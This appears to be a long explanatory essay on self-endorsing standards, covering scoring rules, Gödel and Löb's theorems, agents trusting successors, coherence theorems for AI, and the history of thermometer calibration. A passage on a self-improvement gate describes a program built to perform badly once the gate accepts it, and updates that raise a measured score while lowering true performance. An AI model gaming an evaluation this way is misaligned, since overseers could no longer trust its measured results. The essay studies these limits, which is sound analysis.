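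Joyce thinks that this disqualifies such rules. People whose beliefs imply that they should have other beliefs are much like someone who says "it is raining, but I don't believe it". Joyce also argues that for any probabilities that obey the laws of probability, somebody could have evidence that they are the objective chances, and it would then be rational to hold them. A good measure of accuracy should not give people a reason to abandon rational beliefs, so it has to be strictly proper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, philosophers who argue from accuracy now most commonly assume strictly proper measures.

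Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, object that Lewis's argument doesn't support this use of it. The argument has force because people can see that they are doing worse than they might by a measure they care about. They needn't mind doing worse by a theorist's measure, and if the measure is their own, they can resolve the conflict by changing how they weigh errors instead of changing their beliefs. Blackwell and Drucker also deny that evidence about chances could make every set of probabilities rational. Someone can be certain that an event has a chance of 1, and also certain that it won't happen, without breaking any law of probability. Levinstein, in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, defends strictly proper rules on practical grounds, arguing that people who judge how bad inaccuracy is by its effect on their decisions will end up with such a rule, although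 which one depends on the decisions they expect to face.

The defence may well succeed, but the better it succeeds, the less a forecaster's high opinion of her own probabilities can tell anyone. Under a strictly proper rule, the best forecaster in the world and the worst both recommend themselves, so by the likelihood test the recommendation is worth nothing. (There is a limit to how far such rules extend. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, draw on a proof that no strictly proper rule exists for people whose confidence is a range, such as 60% to 80%, instead of a single number.)

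The penalties forecasters actually receive are more informative. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, a forum post about forecasting, recommends comparing them with the penalties the forecasters should have expected. Someone who gives a 90% probability to each of a hundred events expects an average Brier penalty of 0.09. If only 70 of the events happen, the average is 0.25, and something has gone wrong. But a forecaster can also arrange to pass this check by saying 50% every time. She then expects 0.25 and receives exactly 0.25 whatever happens, so the match is no evidence that she knows anything.

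### Theories that prove their own consistency

In mathematics, a self-endorsement can even be a sign that something is wrong. A formal theory, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, stated so exactly that a computer could check every step of a proof. A theory is consistent if nobody can derive a contradiction in it, such as 0 = 1. Proofs are finite strings of symbols, so mathematicians can represent each one by a code number. They can then express the consistency of Peano arithmetic as a sentence about numbers, "No number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1", which Peano arithmetic might be able to prove.

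In 1931 Kurt Gödel published his second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent theory can prove its own consistency if a computer could list its axioms and it contains enough arithmetic. An inconsistent theory can prove its own consistency, because in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction. If a mathematician derived the consistency of Peano arithmetic from its own axioms, the derivation would therefore show that the axioms contradict each other.

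The argument uses a sentence G that is equivalent, within the theory, to "G has no proof in this theory".

1. Suppose the theory proves G. Then it also proves that G has a proof, since checking a given proof is a simple calculation. But G amounts to the denial of that, so the theory is inconsistent.
2. So if the theory is consistent, G has no proof.
3. The theory is strong enough to prove step 2 about itself. Since "G has no proof" is equivalent to G, it proves "if this theory is consistent, then G".
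4. If the theory also proved its own consistency, it would therefore prove G, and by step 1 it would be inconsistent.

Mathematicians can still prove the consistency of Peano arithmetic by other means, as Gerhard Gentzen did in 1936. Gentzen assigned each proof an ordinal, a kind of number that continues the counting sequence beyond the infinite, and showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. If such a proof existed, repeating this step would produce an endless descending sequence of ordinals. No such sequence exists, so Peano arithmetic cannot prove a contradiction. Most of this reasoning is more elementary than Peano arithmetic, except for the claim that the ordinals Gentzen used contain no endless descending sequence, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove. Gentzen's proof therefore relies on a claim from outside the theory, and it will reassure only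 people who trust that claim at least as much as they trust Peano arithmetic.

Gödel's theorem does not apply to some very weak theories. Dan Willard constructed several that prove their own consistency. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, explains that they do so through an "axiomatic declaration of self-consistency", meaning that their consistency is one of their axioms. Some of these theories prove their consistency for the ordinary notion of proof, but they can't even prove that every number has a next number.

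Pakhomov (2019), in *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency*, finds Willard's axioms not completely natural and gives an example of a theory that proves its own consistency without an axiom declaring it. The theory's axioms provide for each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on individually, but don't allow a proof that the sequence never stops. Much stronger theories can't prove their own consistency. Pakhomov cites a theorem by Pavel Pudlák that rules out such proofs in any consistent theory that has a computer-listable set of axioms and includes even Peano arithmetic without induction. The exceptions show that a consistent theory can prove its own consistency, but somebody who wondered whether one of Willard's theories was consistent would learn nothing from finding the axiom that declares it, because anyone could add a similar axiom to an inconsistent theory.

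In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) argues that philosophers have read too much into Gödel's result. For each particular number, Peano arithmetic proves that the number isn't the code of a proof of 0 = 1. Artemov describes a procedure that produces these proofs and shows that Peano arithmetic proves the procedure always works. Artemov considers this a proof of consistency in the sense David Hilbert intended when he called for such proofs in the 1920s. Gödel's theorem still holds, because Peano arithmetic can't infer that all these sentences are true from the fact that each has a proof.

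Such a procedure exists for inconsistent theories as well. Given a number, it checks whether the number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1. If the number is not, the procedure writes out the check as a proof of that fact. If it is, the procedure uses the contradiction to prove that it is not. Artemov accepts that the existence of a proof inside the theory would not be reassuring by itself. The reassurance is meant to come from an ordinary mathematical argument that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Formalising that argument in Peano arithmetic shows only that it needed no stronger assumptions. This helps someone who worries about hidden assumptions, but not someone who doubts Peano arithmetic itself, since the argument relies on the same principles.

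### Trusting a successor

People who use a theory want its theorems to be true, which is a stronger requirement than consistency. We can say that a theory trusts itself about a particular sentence if it proves "if this sentence has a proof here, then it is true". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a theory like Peano arithmetic proves this only for sentences it already proves. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) sums up the result by saying that a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which the sentence is 0 = 1.

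Löb's theorem also creates a problem for formal models of knowledge. These usually assume that whatever an agent knows is true, and that the agent knows this about itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard models become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences, and proposes two replacements.

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to agents that build other agents. In their example, an agent acts only when it has proved that the action is safe, and it is considering whether to build a faster successor with the same theory and policy. The successor will do things that the first agent hasn't thought of, so to approve it, the first agent would have to prove that any action with a proof of safety is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only for actions that it has already proved safe, which defeats the purpose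 of building a successor. It could approve a successor that used a weaker theory, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the Löbian obstacle and settles for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

Löb's theorem sometimes helps. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) considers a program called DupocBot, which reads another program's code and cooperates if it can find a sufficiently short proof that the other will cooperate. When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, a short proof that both cooperate would cause them to cooperate. The theory can therefore prove that if the statement "both cooperate" has a short proof, it is true. If the length limit is generous enough, a version of Löb's theorem for short proofs then guarantees that such a proof exists, and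 both programs cooperate. This circularity is harmless because the proof brings about the cooperation it proves, just as the metre bar could not be the wrong length while it defined the metre. The same doesn't hold for a proof that an action is safe, because the proof doesn't make the action safe.

Testing a successor, instead of proving things about it, also has limits. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study an automatic gate that accepts or rejects proposed new versions of an agent. They prove that if the versions can be any programs, no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else. For any such gate, there is a program that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Developers can avoid this problem by judging each version on a limited run, where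 a gate can measure performance exactly. But Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which every step raises the limited score and lowers true performance, so the score may not track what developers care about.

An agent can have a weaker form of self-trust if it works with probabilities. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a procedure called a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them while a separate program slowly works out proofs. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true. It requires that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss. If the prices of some easily recognised type of theorem stayed too low, a trader could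 make such profits by buying those shares and waiting for the proofs, so the prices must eventually become accurate for statements of that type.

They derive a theorem about self-trust from this requirement. Suppose a logical inductor estimates the probability of a statement on the assumption that it will later give that statement a probability above 95%. According to *Logical Induction* (2016), a longer treatment, the estimate will be roughly 95% or more, even if the inductor's current probability for the statement is low. The guarantee covers only approximate information about later probabilities, because of sentences like "the later probability of this sentence will be below 50%". Anyone who knew that probability exactly would know whether the sentence was true, and could give it a more accurate probability than the inductor later will.

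Garrabrant and colleagues also show that if a theory is consistent, a logical inductor learns to expect that its program for finding proofs in that theory won't produce a contradiction within any period a computer could specify. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the inductor only becomes confident about limited periods and never proves the theory consistent.

Logical inductors have better grounds for self-trust than a crystal gazer, because proofs from another program settle the bets and can expose bad prices. But the guarantees describe long-run behavior, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees give poor bounds on how long that takes. Someone relying on the prices today would still need to check earlier prices against the proofs.

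## Standards fitted to behaviour, and the measuring stick of utility

A standard can also become impossible to fail because someone wrote it after seeing the behaviour it would judge. This happens easily with expected utility maximisation, the standard that decision theorists apply to agents. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and an agent maximises expected utility if it always picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Writers on AI safety often argue that any sufficiently capable system would behave this way. To test that claim on a real system, we first have to say what behaviour would count as failing.

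### A utility function for anything

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that on one reading nothing can fail. Take any system, list what it does after every possible history of events, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the system does a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The system scores 1 at every step and no rival can score more, so it maximises U. This works for a rock, or for a robot that does nothing but twitch. (If the system sometimes switches itself off, the definition needs a repair, because a rival could depart from the list once, stay on, and collect more points. Scoring every step after the first departure as zero prevents this.)

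In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez summarises Shah's argument that maximising some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. He accepts the argument as technically sound but thinks it misses a connection between coherence and goals.

By the likelihood test, the fact that a system maximises its own U is no evidence that it has a purpose. An agent with a purpose is certain to maximise its own U, but so is a rock, so the likelihood ratio is 1. U also doesn't help predict what the system will do, because nobody can write U down without already knowing that.

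### Three upgrades for three dollars

The usual case for utility functions rests on coherence theorems. Roughly, these state that an agent either acts as if it maximised expected utility or follows a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy would be better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The theorems seem to have no content if every system maximises some utility function, but John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, argued in 2022 that they do, because they measure preferences against a resource such as money.

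Suppose someone with a pepperoni pizza pays a dollar to change it to mushroom, another dollar to change mushroom to anchovy, and a third to change anchovy back to pepperoni. They have the pizza they started with and three dollars less. If they prefer having more money, and a utility function u over toppings explains the three purchases, then

u(mushroom) > u(pepperoni)
u(anchovy) > u(mushroom)
u(pepperoni) > u(anchovy)

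Together these make u(pepperoni) greater than itself, so no such function exists. This disproves the original claim, which was testable and was about toppings and a customer who prefers more money. Someone could still fit a utility function to the customer's whole history of upgrades, or suppose that the customer likes losing money, but either move abandons that claim.

The test doesn't determine which pizza is best. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay by Yudkowsky that uses a similar example, notes that three toppings can be ranked in at least six consistent ways, and that any of these rankings would keep the customer from paying for a series of trades that ends with the original pizza.

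Money can play this part because it adds up across decisions and, other things being equal, more of it is better. Three separate one-dollar payments therefore make a three-dollar loss, which counts against the customer. Wentworth compares money to a literal measuring stick, since lengths along a straight line also add up and a bigger number means a greater distance. An observer can infer an agent's preferences from its spending. If the agent gives up some of the resource to get from Y to X, it prefers X to Y. If it could have reached the same result for less, whatever the circumstances turned out to be, it has failed the test.

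The agent doesn't have to want the resource for its own sake. A hospital administrator may want money only to save lives. If she spends a million dollars to save one patient and refuses to spend $100,000 to save another, she could have saved more patients with the same budget. Wentworth expects the same reasoning to apply to the bacterium *E. coli*, which has to use energy efficiently as it swims in search of food. The theorems' prediction is useful because biologists might find that the bacterium behaves differently.

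But an observer who may choose the resource after seeing the behaviour can make this test as empty as Shah's. The twitching robot looks perfectly efficient if twitches are the resource. Wentworth concedes this in *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic*, a 2024 discussion thread, where he says the theorems get their content from resources that people already have some reason to care about, such as money or energy.

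### Finding the stick

Wentworth's measuring stick problem is how to recognise such a resource in a world where nobody has labelled one. For example, what program could search a simulation with unfamiliar physics and list its resources? The program cannot start from a list of agents and check what they compete for, because the resources are supposed to help find the agents. This is Chisholm's difficulty again, with agents as the cases and resources as the method for recognising them.

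A solution would give a physical meaning to the claim that one part of the world contains an agent and another doesn't. Wentworth hopes it would also set a limit on how much a system can achieve. He measures achievement in bits, where each bit halves the range of states the world might end up in. Tilting and shaking a box to narrow a marble's possible slots from 16 to 4 takes two bits. A system that wastes fewer resources should be able to apply more bits, other things being equal.

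Energy and money are useful for many goals, so a system that throws them away probably won't be good at steering the world toward any particular outcome. Wentworth calls this argument intuitive rather than mathematical, and it relies on already knowing what is useful in our world.

To detect agents, one reader suggested starting from a program that reasons about its own choices, much like DupocBot. The program checks what it could prove about the strange world if it assumed that it would cooperate in a game. If the assumption lets it prove more, the world presumably contains agents whose choices mirror its own. Wentworth objected that low-level physics doesn't include concepts like cooperation. The reader replied that these concepts are part of the program and don't have to appear in the world. Even if that is right, the program would detect only agents that reason as it does.

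### Four objections

People value a thousand dollars less when they already have a million. The pizza argument still holds, because it requires only that more money be better, not that every dollar be worth the same. But the difference matters when inferring the strength of a preference from a price. Suppose a customer's utility rises with the logarithm of their wealth, and a better topping is worth 0.001 units to them. They will pay about $1 for it if they have $1,000 and about $100 if they have $100,000. An observer who assumed that a dollar always meant the same amount of utility would wrongly conclude that the customer's preference had changed. The observer could correct for this with the right utility curve, but that curve is a fact about the customer that the observer would first have to learn.

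Some of Wentworth's readers proposed requiring only that more of the resource is never worse. This condition is too weak, because a billionaire who no longer cares about small sums can buy the three upgrades repeatedly without losing anything they value.

More fuel in the world is bad for an army if the enemy has it, so "more is better" is true only of resources under an agent's own control. To apply the rule, an observer must already know where the agent is and what it controls, which is what the observer was supposed to learn from the resource. A related worry is that people often care about being richer than their neighbours, so giving everyone more money may not make them all better off, even though each of them wants more.

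Agents may also care about how things happen. The customer at the pizzeria might enjoy being upgraded, and so have paid three dollars for three pleasant experiences. A series of choices alone cannot prove that anyone's preferences are circular, because the last pepperoni pizza differs from the first: it comes later and follows two other offers. Somebody has to decide beforehand which differences count. Yudkowsky has replied that training or natural selection would remove a taste for trading in circles. That may be true, but it is a claim about how agents come to exist, not part of any coherence theorem.

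The line between outcomes and histories is also hard to draw. Someone might care only about what a ledger of past events contains on 1 January 2050. That sounds like a preference about an outcome, and they could do anything they liked for years and then alter the ledger. But if nobody can alter it, the same preference governs everything they do until that date.

It is less clear whether circular preferences are a fault when no resource is lost. One reader said that anyone can see the circle without a measuring stick, and another asked why a circle that costs nothing would be a problem. They were answering different questions. The circle alone shows that no utility function over toppings fits the customer, but the lost money is needed to show that the customer has a reason to change.

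Losing money may not persuade an agent that it has done badly. An agent might be indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will then swap $2 for an apple and the apple for $1, and by its own valuations neither trade makes it worse off. By repeating these trades it can lose any amount of money. To call this a loss, we have to give its preference for more money priority over its valuations of apples. Wentworth's argument assumes this priority, so it can show that an agent fails to maximise utility as measured in dollars, but it can't show the agent that dollars are the right measure.

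### Summaries at a distance

A rock "optimises" only its own behaviour, whereas a person put in a messy room may leave it tidier. Wentworth therefore proposes solving the problem by looking for systems that steer things far away from themselves, where "far" means that any influence has to pass through many intermediate stages. According to Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem*, information that passes through enough stages is either perfectly preserved or completely lost. Distant parts of the world therefore affect each other only through the information that survives, which is usually a small summary.

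In *Distributed Decisions*, Wentworth identifies resources with parts of that summary. A cashier in upstate New York knows nothing about station 13 on the company's assembly line in Shenzhen and doesn't need to. But if station 13 starts to cost 10 cents more per item, the cashier will have to charge about 10 cents more. If the line stops for a day and makes 10,000 fewer items, the company's cashiers will have to sell 10,000 fewer. Dollars and items connect the two places, and in principle an observer could discover this from the physics without knowing that the company was an agent.

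Some information that remains relevant at a distance isn't about resources. Someone can learn about the concrete in the factory's walls from the concrete in the shop's walls, but no decision in either place changes those facts. The summary also has to be additive across decisions. Wentworth relies here on *Maxent and Abstractions* (2022), which gives two partial arguments that such summaries are sums of local contributions.

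One argument follows information through successive stages and assumes that everything except the preserved quantities becomes as random as possible. Wentworth calls this argument hand-wavy. It also can't show that the preserved quantities are sums over different places, because it tracks information along a single line. The other argument redraws a system's variables at random, one at a time, so that only information stored in many places survives. It shows that the preserved quantities are sums, except for a few variables. Wentworth doesn't know whether the two methods give the same summaries when the preservation is only approximate, as it would be in any real system.

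A commenter on *Distributed Decisions* wondered how a resource could be perfectly preserved when people think of resources as things they use up. Money fits well enough, since the dollar a buyer spends still exists when the seller has it. Another commenter, who appears to be Wentworth, shared most of this confusion and replied that a resource must meet further conditions, including something about who controls it.

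The proposal also doesn't explain why having more of a resource would be better. A company's toxic waste adds up across its factories, and managers on different continents may need to know the total, but none of them wants more of it. Counting waste as a negative resource would solve this for anyone who already knew that the company disliked waste, but in an unfamiliar world that would require already knowing something about an agent.

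### The dispute over the theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a more basic objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Thornley found that none of the theorems AI safety writers cite states that agents who don't maximise expected utility are liable to follow dominated strategies. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms, and it doesn't mention dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem also concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are transitive and complete.

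Completeness means that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone choosing between two pots of ten dollars is indifferent, because an extra dollar in either pot would make them prefer it. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Money is not a fine measuring stick where there is a gap, because the person has no preference across a range of prices.

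Such a person could lose money through a series of trades. If she swaps the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg, she has lost a dollar. Thornley proposes that she avoid this by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Under this policy, once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she keeps the album, which doesn't go against her preferences because she doesn't prefer the egg to it. Thornley shows that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can work out its later choices in advance.

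Critics have called the policy a patch, or coherence with extra steps. The policy does make her choices depend on the past. If she had inherited the album, she might swap it for the egg, but she won't if she gave up the egg and a dollar to get it. An observer who sees only what she owns will see her respond differently to the same offer, and must again decide whether histories count.

Others objected to Thornley's title. In the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, one commenter said that by the same reasoning there are no impossibility theorems about voting, since people can also reject the assumptions of Kenneth Arrow's theorem. Thornley replied that the definition came from earlier authors. In the 2024 thread he added that coherence theorems do exist on a looser definition, but that they then can't prove that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility, because completeness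 and transitivity are much of what that argument has to establish. Shah thinks that leaving these conditions unstated does little harm, but Thornley thinks it has made researchers overlook AI systems with incomplete preferences, which might be more willing to let people switch them off.

Thornley has the stronger case in this exchange. Wentworth disputes some details but concedes much of the argument, including that the classic theorems start from properties that powerful agents don't obviously have. He had also pointed out that an idealised financial market wastes no resources, yet in general no single utility function describes it. Shah and Wentworth largely agree too. Shah accepts that the theorems are informative about a particular system, where it is usually obvious what the limited resources are, and objects only to deriving danger from intelligence alone. Grace (2021), in *Coherence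 arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives Shah a different answer, arguing that a system isn't coherent just because an observer can rationalise what it does, and that pressure towards coherence could still make goal-directed behaviour more likely.

Nobody has yet produced the program that Wentworth asked for, and even when the resource is known, the theorems don't cover ordinary cases. Real agents waste a little of almost everything, and a very powerful one might produce a huge amount of a resource and waste most of it. In the 2024 thread, Wentworth knew of no theorem about agents that are only approximately coherent. He guessed that such a theorem might link how far a system can steer the world to how much it observes and how little it wastes, but the simplest version had already failed.

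## How thermometers were tested before any could be trusted

Eighteenth-century instrument makers could not check a thermometer against a better one, as anyone can today. They marked the level of the liquid in melting ice as 0 and its level in boiling water as 100, then divided the stem between the marks into equal degrees. Thermometers made this way must agree at 0 and 100, but those filled with different liquids disagree in between. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, one filled with alcohol reads 44 and one filled with water reads 26.

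The philosopher Hasok Chang calls the difficulty of choosing among thermometers the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means relating to laws). The NYU lecture notes *Inventing Temperature*, on Chang's 2004 book of the same name, state the problem in four steps.

1. We want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. We can't observe X directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury.
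3. The inference needs a law, X = f(Y), that gives a temperature for each height.
4. To test the law we would have to know both X and Y, but we can't find out X without the law.

Makers who marked equal degrees on a thermometer assumed that its liquid rises by the same amount for every degree of temperature, which can't be true of mercury, alcohol and water all at once. Defining temperature as whatever a mercury thermometer shows could settle the matter, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* objects that this makes the choice of a standard arbitrary and fixed. According to the entry, scientists have chosen standards for empirical reasons and later replaced them with ones they thought more accurate, so they treated temperature as something a thermometer could get wrong.

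### Mixing hot and cold water

In 1772 the Genevan naturalist Jean-André De Luc published a test of thermometers that mixed water to produce known temperatures. Equal amounts of water at the freezing point and water at the boiling point, mixed without losing heat, should end up exactly halfway between the two. On De Luc's scale water froze at 0 and boiled at 80, so halfway was 40. In that mixture a thermometer filled with mercury read 38.6, while those filled with other liquids read 37.8 (olive oil), 37.2 (camomile oil), 33.7 (alcohol) and 19.2 (water). De Luc tried other proportions as well, and mercury stayed within 1.4 degrees of the calculated value. He concluded that nature had surely given us mercury for making thermometers.

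Unlike Roxanne's check of her fuel gauge, this was a test that mercury could have failed. But the calculated values depended on De Luc's assumption that warming water by five degrees takes the same amount of heat wherever on the scale it starts (in modern terms, that the specific heat of water is constant). To check this, he would have needed a thermometer whose degrees he already knew to be equal.

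Most theories of the time treated heat as a fluid called caloric, but different versions implied different temperatures for De Luc's mixtures of hot and cold water. John Dalton noted in 1808 that hot and cold water shrink slightly when mixed. In the version he favoured, shrinking reduces water's capacity for heat, so the mixture must be hotter than De Luc had calculated. Dalton thought that mixing freezing and boiling water would prove little until someone established whether water's specific heat is constant. René-Just Haüy, who held a different version, had argued in 1803 that the mixture must be cooler than De Luc thought. Mercury was less accurate than it had seemed if Dalton was right, but if Haüy was right, mercury or one of the oils might have been exactly correct.

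Others hoped that gases would do better. In 1802 Dalton and Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac each found that all gases expand by the same fraction when warmed by the same amount, which suggested that gases respond to temperature alone. As Chang points out, this doesn't show that they expand evenly, because all gases might expand faster and faster as they get hotter. In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace tried to prove that they expand evenly by deriving it from assumptions about how particles of caloric repel one another, but nobody could test those assumptions either.

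### Regnault's comparisons

The French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a test that needed no theory of heat. If a type of thermometer is accurate, all thermometers of that type must agree. Regnault called this comparability and published his test results in 1847. These are some of his readings from mercury thermometers made with two kinds of glass, next to the reading of an air thermometer, which uses the pressure of trapped air.

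| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

At the top of the range, the two mercury thermometers were 6.5 degrees apart. Regnault then compared two air thermometers, one filled with air about a quarter less dense than the air in the other. They never differed by more than 0.3 degrees, even near 340. He decided to use only air thermometers for temperatures above 100.

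Regnault did assume that an object has only one temperature at a time. Chang calls this the principle of single value and thinks neither logic nor experience can establish it. People rely on it because they can't accept something as a real property if it violates the principle. Chang grants that such principles might be false, but without this one, a disagreement between two thermometers would not show that anything was wrong.

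Regnault's apparatus also contained a mercury thermometer. Some of the trapped air sat in thin tubes outside the heated bulb, and Regnault used mercury to measure its temperature, although his own results had discredited mercury. Chang defends this on the grounds that the tubes held little air and stayed at fairly low temperatures, where mercury is reasonably accurate. Regnault was also testing whether the final readings agreed, however he had obtained them. (An error that affected both air thermometers equally would still have escaped him.)

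If thermometers of the same type disagree by 6.5 degrees, that is strong evidence against the type. A defender of mercury could recommend only one kind of glass, but would then have to show that thermometers made from that glass agree. Agreement is much weaker evidence that a type is accurate. If air at every density expanded a little too much at high temperatures, all air thermometers would read too high, and Regnault's comparisons would have come out the same. He also compared air with sulphuric acid gas, which read 317.7 when air read 320.7. The agreement among air thermometers doesn't show which gas was closer to the truth. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) concludes that Regnault had shown the air thermometer to be more consistent than its rivals, but had not proved it correct.

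Regnault was also lucky to get a clear result. If several types of thermometer had passed but disagreed with one another, or if none had passed, his test could not have shown which type was best. De Luc's test would always have given an answer, but only people who accepted its assumptions about heat would have had reason to accept that answer.

### Using a thermometer to correct itself

Chang describes the history of thermometry as a case of epistemic iteration, in which people use a standard they suspect is imperfect to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first. He compares this to wearing scratched glasses, which can help their owner see the scratches. People first judged heat by touch. They noticed that liquids expand when things feel hotter and built thermoscopes, which show whether one thing is hotter than another but have no numbers. Thermoscopes then corrected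 the sense of touch. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, gives the example of caves, which feel warmer in winter but are actually warmer in summer.

Chang's simplest example comes from Daniel Fahrenheit, who wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two liquids but found that the temperature of the vessel affected the result. To avoid this, the vessel had to start at the temperature of the mixture, which was what he was trying to measure. According to the NYU notes, Chang suggests starting with the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two liquids, measuring the mixture, then repeating the experiment with the vessel at the measured temperature. If the mixture alone would be at 60 degrees, the vessel starts at 50, and the vessel's starting temperature has a weight of one tenth in the result, the first three measurements are 59, 59.9 and 59.99 degrees.

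Repetition removes the error due to the vessel because a better starting temperature leads to a better result, but it does not correct an error in the thermometer. If the thermometer had read two degrees too high, Fahrenheit would have measured 61, then 61.9, then 61.99, and the results would still have settled on 62.

Physicists later applied iteration to the thermometer itself. In 1854 William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, gave a definition of temperature that doesn't mention any particular substance. Imagine an ideal engine, with no friction or wasted heat, that takes in heat Q₁ from a body at temperature T₁ and gives out heat Q₂ to a body at T₂. Thomson defined the ratio of the temperatures as the ratio of the heats:

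T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

Nobody can build such an engine, but a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would give the same temperatures. Air is only nearly ideal, so Thomson and James Joule tested how far real gases differ from an ideal one. They forced gases through a narrow opening, where an ideal gas would keep its temperature and a real one cools slightly. They calculated that between 0 and 300 degrees an air thermometer is wrong by at most about 0.4 degrees, which supported Regnault's choice.

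Their calculation used temperatures from ordinary thermometers, though, and they made the correction only once. The NYU notes describe how Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier turned it into a repeated procedure in 1887. They wrote the law for a real gas as

pv = (1 − φ)RT

where p is the pressure, v the volume, R a constant, T the absolute temperature and φ the gas's departure from the ideal. The experiments gave

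φ = 0.001173 (p/p₀)(T₀/T)³

where p₀ is standard pressure and T₀ is the temperature of melting ice. We need T to calculate φ, and φ to calculate T. The solution is to put the uncorrected air temperature into the formula for φ, use the result to correct the thermometer, and repeat with the corrected temperature.

This works because φ is so small, about 0.1% for air near the freezing point. If the first value of T is wrong by 0.1%, φ will be wrong by about 0.3% of its value, and the corrected temperature will be wrong by only about four parts in a million. This figure assumes that the formula for φ is right, so Chang also requires physicists to show that the corrections shrink for each gas and that all gases lead to the same scale.

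### Whether agreement is enough

Chang concludes from this history that measurements are justified by how well they support one another, since none rests on an independent foundation. Philosophers call this view coherentism. Chang's version is "progressive", because a later system can be more precise or more consistent than an earlier one. But Chang denies that progress means getting closer to the truth, since nobody can compare measurements with the truth directly. Bas van Fraassen makes a similar point about whether a column of liquid rises evenly with temperature. Before anyone has built a thermometer, he writes, "there is no thermometer to settle that question".

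A coherent system can be wrong throughout. Isaac discusses Coordinated Universal Time, which the philosopher Eran Tal has studied. It is a weighted average of atomic clocks around the world, and it gives more weight to clocks that have agreed well with its earlier results. If most of the clocks drifted together, they would keep their weight, and a clock that had stayed accurate would lose some. The same kind of drift went unnoticed in the BIPM's working kilograms. Timekeepers guard against shared drift by checking the clocks against special caesium clocks, which track the atomic process that defines the second.

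Jalloh (2024), in *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement*, finds that the danger is greatest when scientists extend a scale beyond the range of existing instruments, for example to temperatures at which mercury freezes. They can compare the new instrument with the old one only where both work, so they won't notice an error that begins outside that range. They also have to assume that the two instruments measure the same quantity, because otherwise a difference between their readings wouldn't be an error.

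Jalloh argues that physicists can partly test that assumption. Two quantities can be equal only if they have the same dimensions, so a mass can't equal a length, and this rule doesn't depend on how the instruments measuring them work. Checking dimensions can reveal a confusion between force and pressure, but not between energy and torque, which have the same dimensions. De Luc could not have used it to decide which liquid to trust.

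Isaac accepts Chang's history but thinks that successful measurement does reveal facts about the world. In the early 20th century, physicists measured Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole of a substance, by methods that had little in common. Jean Perrin calculated it from the random jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid. Robert Millikan used oil drops to measure the charge of one electron, then divided the known charge of a mole of electrons by the result. The jiggling that Perrin relied on only interfered with Millikan's measurement. Other physicists used the blue of the sky or the radiation from hot bodies. All of them assumed that matter is made of particles, but none assumed how many there are in a mole, so their answers could have differed.

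The answers also became more precise, from four significant figures in 1911 to nine by 2014. Isaac argues that scientists can't achieve this by adjusting their definitions. Biologists can choose to count birds as dinosaurs, but no change of definition would have let Regnault treat 354.0 and 360.5 as the same number. When early researchers found that the boiling point of water varied with the vessel, they chose the vessels that gave the steadiest readings, which was possible only because some readings were steady. Isaac concludes that successful measurement is "incontrovertible evidence" of fixed points in nature, such as the freezing point of oxygen, and of the distances between them. These would remain even if scientists completely changed their theory of heat.

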